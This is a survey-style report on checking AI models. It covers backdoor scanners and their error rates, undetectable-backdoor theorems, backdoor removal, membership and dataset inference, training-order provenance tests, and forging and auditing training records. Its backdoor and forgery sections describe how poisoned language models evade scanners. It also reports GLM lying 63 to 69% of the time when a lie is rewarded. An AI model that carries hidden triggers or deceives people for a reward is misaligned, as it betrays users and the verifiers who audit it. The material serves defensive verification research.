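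The team also ran BAIT on four of the model families:

| Poisoned models | Number | Flagged by the new scanner | Flagged by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. But its percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, rather than whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same models.

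In a harder test, the trigger made models write insecure code. The scanner caught five of the six models, counting a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of the search for candidates. The final step used a different score for each kind of behaviour, so a verifier who didn't think to check for insecure code could find the right trigger and still clear the model.

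Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and may miss others, including non-malicious ones that developers insert to identify their own models.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking text related to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. In Tanveer's smaller version of the test, a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data produced the target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs but never produced the trigger. A model with directly edited weights produced neither the phrase nor the trigger. This would be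 expected if the model had no poisoned examples to memorise, though one model is little evidence.

### Findings of the TrojAI programme

The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and held a series of competitions in which the organisers tested research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, language tasks, game-playing agents and, later, large language models.

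*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares the two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Detectors that worked in one field, such as image recognition, needed a lot of extra work before they were useful in another.

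The programme also found "natural trojans", which are triggers that nobody planted. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate backdoor. A scanner can therefore correctly detect a trigger in a model whose publisher did nothing wrong. To show intent, an accuser would need other evidence, such as poisoned examples in the training data or a target output that only an attacker would want.

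BAIT came first in TrojAI's nineteenth round, on large language models, with a perfect AUROC of 1.00. That score covers only the kinds of backdoor in that round, and Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem. They warn that newer attacks can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which leaves no fixed string to reconstruct.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They made the task easier by assuming that the verifier already knew what the backdoor did and only needed to find what set it off. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, was designed around the similar concern that many earlier defences rely on information about the trigger that a real verifier would not have.

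### Scanners with high error rates

Tanveer's study also includes a scanner that can work without a trusted original. It inserts rare tokens into prompts and checks the output for signs of harmful actions, such as an unprompted request to start a program. It labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

In the first test, the scanner labelled all three backdoored models correctly, but it also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. In a later test with 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", and it did not use the label "clean" in either test.

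The "suspicious" label is therefore useless for deciding which models are safe. The "backdoored" label looks much more informative, since no clean model received it, but Tanveer had adjusted the rules using some of the same models. He says the results support using the scanner to gather evidence but do not show that it can approve clean models. The scanner would also struggle to detect a backdoor like PoisonGPT's, which produces a false statement rather than an action.

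Self-feeding requires fewer resources and needs only the model's text output. The verifier starts with an ordinary prompt, then uses each answer as the next prompt, in the hope that the text will drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested this on six backdoored models, with 20 starting prompts each and up to ten steps per prompt.

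The method triggered a backdoor in 23 of 120 cases (19%), while repeating the same prompt ten times did so in only one case. Because the verifier needs just one success per model, the method caught five of the six models, but it never triggered the backdoor in Gemma 3. Even a low success rate per prompt can therefore be useful. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 prompts would catch a backdoor about 64% of the time.

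The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of prompts too. The method raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama 3.2, one of them because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. It raised only one alarm on the backdoored version, so a verifier comparing the two would have suspected the clean one.

The test was also easier than a real search is likely to be. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 1% in one of the models used to test BAIT. The triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials", which are much more likely than a secret code to come up in ordinary conversation. And the models responded with the name of an attack category, so the verifier knew exactly what to look for.

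### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may never catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test. In their scenario, a client pays a company to train a classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

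Their definition of "undetectable" compares the backdoored model with one that the company trained honestly. Let $D$ be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{honest model})=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ is a measure of security, such as the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that quickly becomes tiny as $n$ grows. In other words, the test's detection rate is almost the same as its false-positive rate. A test that catches half the backdoored models would also flag about half the honest ones.

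The first theorem is about a verifier who can only send queries. The attacker adds a step to the classifier that checks the fine detail of the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Only the attacker has the private key needed to sign inputs, so the verifier cannot feasibly trigger the backdoor by sending queries. The proof works for any classifier, and its only assumption is that secure digital signatures exist. However, a verifier who can examine the model might notice the extra step.

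The second theorem assumes the verifier has full access to the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. Their first layer consists of random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker chooses the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. For another, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

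Khilar summarises later work that extends these results. One paper covers pretrained image models, and another describes a class of deep networks with backdoors that a verifier would miss even with full access and unlimited computing power.

These theorems apply to attackers who carefully construct the weights, so scanners may still work against attackers who fine-tune a model on poisoned examples, as in most of the experiments above. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that attackers who fine-tune in this way can't plant a cryptographic backdoor. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, but a signature scheme is secure only if nobody can learn to recognise valid signatures from examples. If Kaneko is right, a verifier with the weights could reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples.

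Despite the theorems, a verifier can also detect tampering with another publisher's model by comparing the copy with the original. The theorems matter most when the publisher is the attacker and no clean version has ever existed.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, show how to do this for some problems, even if the backdoor is undetectable. An attacker may have chosen the original input, so the user works out the correct answer from the model's responses to random inputs instead of relying on its response to that one.

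Suppose the correct answers follow a simple rule, $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, and the inputs are whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The model $h$ is right on 99% of inputs, and the attacker controls its answers to the rest. To find $f(x)$, the user picks a random number $r$ and calculates

$$h(x+r)-h(r)$$

The attacker can choose $x$ but not the random number $r$, so $x+r$ and $r$ are each equally likely to be any input. Each has a 1% chance of being an input that the attacker controls, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats this with 11 random values of $r$ and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error is less than one in ten million.

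This guarantee depends on the task, not the model. The correct answers must follow a known kind of mathematical pattern, at least approximately, and nobody has shown that correct answers to questions in ordinary language follow one.

For language models, the available methods have only experimental support. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents one that plants new backdoors with known triggers, which causes the model to represent the known and unknown backdoors in similar ways. Training the model to respond normally to the known triggers then weakens the unknown backdoor too. Afterwards, the original triggers worked 4.41% of the time on average. The researchers could measure this because they knew the original triggers, but a user who doesn't know them has no direct way to check what remains.

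Rounding the weights may also help. Tanveer rounded three models with working backdoors to 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and none of them produced the exact target afterwards. He warns that rounding may not work against an attacker who plans for it.

Other treatments can make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on deliberately difficult prompts had this effect, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that removal can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that the model is clean.

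Anyone who tries these treatments should keep an untouched copy of the model and its hash, because a treatment that makes the model safer to use also destroys the best evidence of what the publisher released.

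## Testing a claimed training dataset from the finished model

Training leaves traces of the data in a model's weights, which a verifier can use to test the publisher's claims about that data. A publisher can make three claims about a dataset D, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it in the finished model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on D | The model handles D differently from similar data that it never saw | No trace of D, which is weak evidence |
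| The model trained only on D | Almost none, because nobody can test every other dataset | A trace of any dataset outside D |
| The model did not train on D | No trace of D, which is weak evidence | A trace of D |

Failing to find traces of a dataset is weak evidence that a model didn't train on it, because most tests miss many of the datasets that were used. Suppose a test detects 30% of the datasets that a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the verifier starts with a 50% probability that the publisher used D, a positive result raises it to 86%, but a negative result only lowers it to 42%. The finished model can therefore provide good evidence for "trained on D" and against the other two claims, but little evidence for those two. A publisher who wants to prove that a model trained only on licensed data would need to supply training records.

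### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues studied it as a privacy threat, since it could reveal that a patient's record was in a hospital dataset. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions on its training examples differ from its predictions on other examples.

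A simpler version uses only the loss, which is usually lower on text that the model has seen. The verifier picks a threshold $\tau$ and concludes that example $x$ was in the training data of model $f$ if

$$\ell(f,x)<\tau$$

This rule confuses familiar text with easy text. A nursery rhyme can have a lower loss than a page of chemistry even if the model trained only on the chemistry. Later methods therefore ask how much more likely the observed loss is if the model trained on $x$:

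$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P(\text{observed loss}\mid\text{trained with }x)}{P(\text{observed loss}\mid\text{trained without }x)}$$

Researchers can estimate both probabilities for a small model by training many copies with and without $x$. For a large language model, training even one extra copy would cost too much.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests also often flag examples that merely resemble something in the training data. In their hypothetical court case, the accused company could discredit an auditor who relied on such a test by showing that it also flags many similar examples the company never used. Rezaei and Liu conclude that current tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but not which of them was in the training data.

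### Pooling many weak signals

The loss on one example says little, but the average over thousands can be informative. Dataset inference compares the average loss on D with the average on held-out data, which comes from the same source but which the model did not train on. With $n_D$ examples from D and $n_H$ held-out ones, a common test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar\ell_H-\bar\ell_D}{\sqrt{s_H^2/n_H+s_D^2/n_D}}$$

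where $\bar\ell$ is an average loss and $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual losses.

Suppose the average loss is 2.95 on D and 3.00 on the held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. With 100 examples in each group, $t$ is about 0.7, a difference that chance would easily produce. With 5,000 in each, the same difference gives a $t$ of 5 and a p-value of about one in 3.5 million, so chance would very rarely produce it.

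Pratyush Maini, Mohammad Yaghini and Nicolas Papernot introduced dataset inference in 2021 to help the owner of a private dataset detect stolen models. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, describe how the original method works for image classifiers:

1. The owner trains a model on the private images.
2. The owner adds random noise to each image until the model mislabels it, and records how much noise that took. Images from the training data tend to need more. The owner does this for some private images and some public ones.
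3. The owner trains a small scoring model to tell private images from public ones using these measurements.
4. The owner repeats the measurements on the suspect model, runs them through the scoring model, and tests whether the private images have a higher average score.

The method needs only query access, though measuring 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries. Its developers reported that ten private images could be enough for 95% confidence.

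### An innocent model flagged as stolen

A small p-value shows that a model handles two sets of data differently, but not necessarily because it trained on one of them. Szyller and Asokan demonstrated this in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They randomly split its 50,000 training images in half, then trained the "owner's" model on half A and an innocent party's model on half B. They then used dataset inference to test both models for signs of half A.

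The test correctly flagged the owner's model, with a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. It also flagged the innocent model, with a p-value of about $10^{-12}$, even though the two halves had no images in common. Szyller and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, using ten private images per test, and ran it on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories.

| Training data | Score difference, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Score difference, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
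|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A (owner) | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ | 1.80 | $10^{-30}$ |
| Half B (innocent) | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.32 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Public comparison images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The last row shows why the original study missed the problem. Its innocent model was trained on the same public images that the owner used for comparison. Such a model would tend to favour the public images over the private ones, which makes it unusually easy to recognise as innocent.

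Testing more images strengthened the false accusation, and using a larger scoring model or giving it more data did not solve the problem. Szyller and colleagues argue mathematically that models trained on data from the same source respond similarly to new images, but this may not be the whole explanation. If half A and the public images are truly interchangeable, a model trained on neither should treat them alike, so the scoring model or the choice of public images probably favoured half A too.

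The same mistake could easily happen in business, for example if two banks buy different batches of synthetic data from one vendor. Szyller and Asokan advise against using dataset inference unless the owner can guarantee that the data is unlike anyone else's.

The method can also miss real theft. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's own images, but altered each image during training to cause mistakes. This technique, called adversarial training, normally makes a model harder to fool. It also hid the theft, raising the p-value to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

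### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more general objection. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the data. For a particular text $x$, the false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\,\sim\,\text{training without }x}\big[T(f,x)\text{ counts as a positive result}\big]$$

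where $T$ is the test's score. Measuring this rate would mean retraining the model many times without $x$. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and the cost would be enormous even if they did.

Accusers usually estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other texts that the model has not seen and counting the false alarms. The rate they need is how often the test would flag $x$ across models trained without $x$, which can be very different. Suppose that, because of random variation in training, half of all models trained without $x$ would still have an unusually low loss on it. If the accuser tests the one available model on 1,000 other unseen texts and gets no false alarms, the false-positive rate will appear to be close to zero, but for $x$ it is 50%.

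A ranking test avoids this problem if $x$ was chosen at random from a set of equally likely alternatives. The accuser checks whether the model's loss on $x$ is among the lowest in the set. But ordinary documents rarely have suitable alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues find faults in three common substitutes.

Texts published after the model's training data ends are a poor comparison set for testing whether the model trained on older texts. They mention newer events, so a model can predict them less accurately than the older texts even if it trained on neither. A newspaper that compared its 2016 articles with its 2023 articles could get a tiny p-value from this difference alone.

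Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference in content. Researchers did this for OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with scientific papers from the months on either side of its February 2023 cutoff. But the developer may have stopped collecting papers long before the cutoff, in which case the model was trained on neither group. Some developers add newer data without changing the stated date. The method can also test only recent texts, which are less likely than older ones to have been copied across the web and memorised.

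The third substitute is an author's unpublished drafts. A finished article is usually better written than its drafts, which can lower the model's loss on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every line of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" because of the reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it was trained on the book.

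The objection applies to testing data when no random choice was made in advance. A dataset's owner could avoid much of the problem by randomly choosing which records to publish and which to hold back. The held-back records would have to stay secret, because a model's publisher who also trained on them would erase the difference between the two sets. The owner would also have to consider whether other websites had quoted the published records.

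### Planting random markers

Owners can make the ranking test valid by planting a random marker, or canary, in their data before anyone collects it. For example, a news site could generate a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code. If the site later suspects a model, it compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on other numbers that it could have generated. If the site makes an accusation only when the real marker ranks among the top $k$ of $N$ candidates,

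$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

If a model never encountered the real number, that number is equally likely to have any rank among the candidates. Its chance of ranking first among 10,000 is therefore at most one in 10,000. The accuser doesn't need to know anything else about the model's training data.

The marker must be random and useless to human readers, so that nobody writes about it elsewhere. A positive result doesn't show where the model's publisher got the data, because someone could have copied the page, marker included, to another site. The publisher may also strip hidden text before training, and a marker added today won't be in data collected last year.

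A watermark spreads the marker throughout the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner's software chooses green ones more often when it generates text. A model trained on enough of this text will also tend to use green words more often. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a passage contains 28 green words where ordinary writing would have about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is about $7\times10^{-14}$. According to research they cite, the effect is detectable even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

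Radioactive data applies a similar idea to images. The owner makes tiny changes to some images, and a model trained on them has a lower loss on the altered versions than on the originals. Szyller and Asokan marked 10% of CIFAR-10 this way and got a detection score of 0.202. Adversarial training cut the score to 0.003 and lowered the model's accuracy from 85% to 81%, so a publisher willing to lose a few points of accuracy can remove the marker.

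An accuser who has no marker in the data may still get the model to reproduce a passage from it. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt doesn't reveal it. As with markers, the model could have been trained on a copy of the text from elsewhere.

### Testing the order of the training data

Most developers shuffle their data before training a language model, so a verifier can use the random order without anyone having to plant a signal in the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) relies on models' tendency to remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model came from a particular training run, its loss should tend to be lower on passages from late in that run.

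The verifier takes a random sample of $n$ passages and records when each one came up in training. The test then compares two rankings of the passages, one by training time, $t_i$, and one by the probability the suspect model assigns to them, $\mu(x_i)$. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\rho=\text{Spearman}\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

Dividing by $\mu_0(x_i)$, the probability from an unrelated reference model, corrects for the fact that some passages are easy for any model. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect model has no connection to the training run. Because the order was random, $\rho$ should then be close to zero, whatever the passages contain. To get a p-value, the verifier converts $\rho$ to a t-statistic:

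$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a $t$ of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16. A million passages give a $t$ of 10 and a p-value of about $10^{-23}$.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models whose training order is available. The p-value was about $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases. Six control models that had not trained in the tested Pythia orders all had p-values above 0.1. Three Pythia fine-tunes largely escaped detection, but they had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with loss on the original training text rising from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

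Unlike some comparisons of outputs, the test can tell apart two models that trained on nearly the same text in different orders.

How much data the verifier needs depends on the type of access:

| What the verifier can see | Method | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Correlate them with the training order | 100,000 passages of 64 tokens | p-value of $10^{-8}$ or lower for 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes |
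| Text answers to chosen prompts | Check whether the next token matches the training text | 3 million prompts, one answer each | p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B |
| Only text the model has already written | Count phrases shared with each part of the training data | 19.2 million tokens | Median p-value of 0.00026 for an unmodified Pythia model |
| Only text the model has already written | Compare with copies of the original model whose final training data was reshuffled | 640 tokens | Median p-value of 0.0014 for OLMo 2 7B |

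The last method needs very little text but requires retraining part of the original model several times. With only two retrained copies, its results also varied widely, and a quarter of the trials had p-values above 0.06. Querying a commercial model is much cheaper. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that 8 million short passages would cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

### The Pythia model with the wrong training data

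The order test also exposed a false claim about a widely used research model. EleutherAI released Pythia models trained on two versions of the Pile, a large text collection, one with duplicate documents and one with them removed. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated version. Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of 0.91 when they tested the model against that version's training order, and about $10^{-60}$ when they tested it against the order of the version with duplicates.

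This is very strong evidence that the documentation is wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues suspect a labelling mistake, and an earlier release of the same model did match its stated data, which would fit a mix-up of files. Comparing the model's weights with those of the ordinary Pythia-2.8b would show whether somebody had uploaded that model under the wrong name.

### Limits of the order test

The order test detects a connection to a particular training run. If two companies train on the same dataset in different random orders, testing one company's model against the other's order will not show that it used the data. A negative result therefore contradicts the claim that a model was trained on D only if the order comes from the suspect model's own training.

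Few developers publish that order, often because they fear copyright claims or want to protect a commercial advantage. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. This could support a claim that the model trained on Wikipedia, but not claims about the rest of the data.

A dishonest publisher could also invent an order after training by measuring the model's loss on any set of passages and listing those with the lowest loss last. A perfect match would look suspicious because genuine correlations are so small, but the publisher could shuffle the list until the correlation looked normal. The p-value is valid only if the order was fixed before training, so the verifier needs evidence of that, such as a dated hash.

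### Models that call themselves Claude

A model's own statements are sometimes the first sign that it was trained on another model's outputs. In July 2026, users reported that two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, had called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model. This raised suspicion that they had been distilled from Claude. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude's outputs to train a competing model.

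Berczi and Kim (2026), in *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, tested whether these models had learned only the name or also some of Claude's behaviour. They gave seven models different identities and compared the answers. According to SoylentNews, GLM normally gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics politically sensitive in China, but that rose to 85% when the prompt said "you are Claude". Kimi could also be prompted to use the name, but its censorship hardly changed.

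The researchers also tried prompts that rewarded a lie, such as one offering a job to anyone who said they had finished a task. GLM lied 63 to 69% of the time, but only 22% when told it was Claude. Other identities, particularly that of a helpful assistant, also made GLM lie less, so the result is less specific to Claude than it looks. Kimi almost never lied under any name.

Berczi and Kim wrote that the result "is not proof of a distillation", though they believe it shows that Claude's self-concept is embedded in the models' weights. A model could learn Claude's name and behaviour from the many conversations with Claude and articles about it on the web. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a language model starts with no default personality and learns to imitate whoever wrote the text in front of it. Its developer then trains it to play one character consistently.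 If that training is incomplete, the model may slip into another character from its training data.

To judge how much the name is worth as evidence, a verifier would need to know how often models call themselves Claude with and without distillation:

$$\frac{P(\text{calls itself Claude}\mid\text{distilled from Claude})}{P(\text{calls itself Claude}\mid\text{not distilled from Claude})}$$

If the figures were 60% and 30% (invented for the example), the name would only double the odds of distillation. Both probabilities likely depend on the prompt and on how much recent web text the training data contains, so a verifier would have to measure them on comparable models with known histories.

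A model that never calls itself Claude may still have been distilled from it, because a publisher can easily delete the name from Claude's outputs before training on them. A model can also stop using the name later, as Kimi did. According to SoylentNews, it stopped calling itself Claude unprompted after 20 July, but this doesn't show whether Moonshot AI changed the weights or only the instructions that its service gives the model. A verifier who had saved the downloadable weights could repeat the questions without those instructions.

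A developer who wants stronger evidence of distillation could watermark its model's answers by making them favour a secret list of "green" words. If another company's model then favoured the same words, the developer could calculate how likely that was to happen by chance. Nobody can calculate how likely a model is to call itself Claude by chance.

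## Verifying training records by replaying parts of the run

A finished model provides little evidence about which data its publisher left out of training. Training records can provide much more, if the verifier can tell that they are genuine. Repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights is an unreliable test, because the weights rarely match even when the records are genuine.

Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way:

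$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta g_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As noted earlier, runs with different random starting weights end at different weights. Using the same seed doesn't fully solve the problem, because rounding still differs between graphics cards. Each step builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, point out that the "deterministic mode" in most training software makes a run repeatable only on the same machine.

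A short stretch of training is much easier to reproduce. If the publisher saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, the verifier can load it, repeat the next 50 steps and get almost the same weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what the checkpoint has to include besides the weights: the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the dataset. If any of these is missing, the replay can produce different weights even when the publisher was honest.

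### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a way for publishers to prove that they trained a model. The publisher saves the weights every $n$ steps, along with the training settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The publisher encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so nobody else can copy it and claim to have been first. The dataset can stay private until the verifier asks for particular examples, which must match their hashes.

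The verifier first examines the starting weights. If the publisher says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether each layer's values fit the stated distribution. If they came from a base model, that model needs its own training record. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start.

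Next, the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats $n$ steps on the listed examples and compares the result, $W'$, with the next saved weights:

$$\lVert W'_{t+n}-W_{t+n}\rVert\le\delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes but much smaller than the distance between separately trained models. If replaying an honest record gives weights 0.01 away from the recorded ones, and separate runs end 10 apart, a tolerance of 0.05 would accept the honest record and reject weights from another run. The right value depends on the hardware, the model and the length of the segment.

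To save work, the verifier replays only the largest changes in each epoch (one full pass through the training data). Changes in an honest run tend to be small, but a forger who joins two unrelated runs has to include a large one somewhere.

The records can be very large. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, and a common optimizer stores two four-byte numbers per weight, which adds 56 GB. A hundred full checkpoints would therefore take 7 TB.

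### Cheaper forgeries and a stricter test

Jia and colleagues had argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training honestly. A year later, all seven of them helped show otherwise in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The team produced false records that passed the check with less computation than honest training. Their attacks exploited the tolerance, which leaves room for false steps, and the predictable choice of segments, which lets a forger steer the verifier towards sound ones. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both resistance to forgery and use on very large models as unsolved.

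In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set the harder goal of catching a publisher who lies about the training data, even one willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original training.

Their first defence takes away the publisher's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. A random seed $z$ determines both, and the publisher has to calculate it from the hashes of all the training examples:

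$$z=H\big(H(d_1),H(d_2),\ldots,H(d_m),r\big)$$

The publisher can choose only $r$, a short number that allows several runs on the same data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the examples, so a forger can't design examples that push the weights towards a chosen result. The rule would also help the order test described in the previous section, since a publisher could no longer invent a convenient order after training.

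The second defence relies on the same tendency as the order test, that models remember recent examples best. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the verifier calculates

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen data}-\text{loss on }d$$

In honest runs, the average of $M$ for a segment's data usually peaks at the checkpoint saved just after that segment. If a forger invents checkpoints by blending two real ones, the peaks are missing. The team tested this mainly on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests needed about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any replayed segments.

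A memorisation test can't reveal extra data that the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the memorisation results looked normal, but the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and replaying it exposed the addition. They accept that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't rule out a backdoor or a few copyrighted works. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

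### Committing to the record before a random draw

If a forger can predict which segments the verifier will replay, only those segments need to be genuine. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, therefore choose the segments at random, after the publisher can no longer change them:

1. The publisher posts a blueprint of the run, with its dataset, architecture and settings, to a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit.
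2. During training, the publisher saves a checkpoint at the start and end of every 50-step segment. After each epoch, the publisher posts a single hash that covers all of that epoch's checkpoints.
3. A random draw then picks the segments to check, using a number that didn't exist when the publisher posted the hash.
4. The verifier confirms that the chosen checkpoints match the hash, and replays the segments.

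For each segment, the verifier compares the replayed weights $\hat W$ with the committed ones:

$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat W-W_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\lVert\hat W-W_{\text{start}}\rVert}$$

A truthfully recorded segment has an error close to zero. If the publisher skipped the training and saved the same weights as both start and end, the error is exactly 1. The verifier sets the tolerance by replaying segments of their own training run on the same blueprint.

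Drawing after every epoch lets the publisher delete the checkpoints that weren't picked, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the team's tests. But a publisher who knows that there will be ten checks can safely fake the rest of the run after the tenth. The verifier can prevent this by giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, or by waiting to draw until the publisher has committed the whole run.

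The segments must also form one chain, with each segment's end matching the next one's start and the last segment's end matching the published model. Otherwise a publisher could record an honest run and release a different model. Nguyen and colleagues describe this check but haven't built it, and their experiments didn't use a real ledger.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose a publisher fabricated a share $s$ of the segments, and every fabricated segment fails when replayed. One random draw picks a genuine segment with probability $1-s$. If the verifier draws $k$ segments, the chance that all of them are genuine is at most $(1-s)^k$, so

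$$P(\text{detection})\ge 1-(1-s)^k$$

With 20% of segments fabricated and ten checks, the probability is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. To find the number of checks needed for 95% detection, the verifier solves $(1-s)^k\le 0.05$:

$$k\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}$$

| Share of segments fabricated | Detection with 10 checks | Detection with 59 checks | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
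| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |

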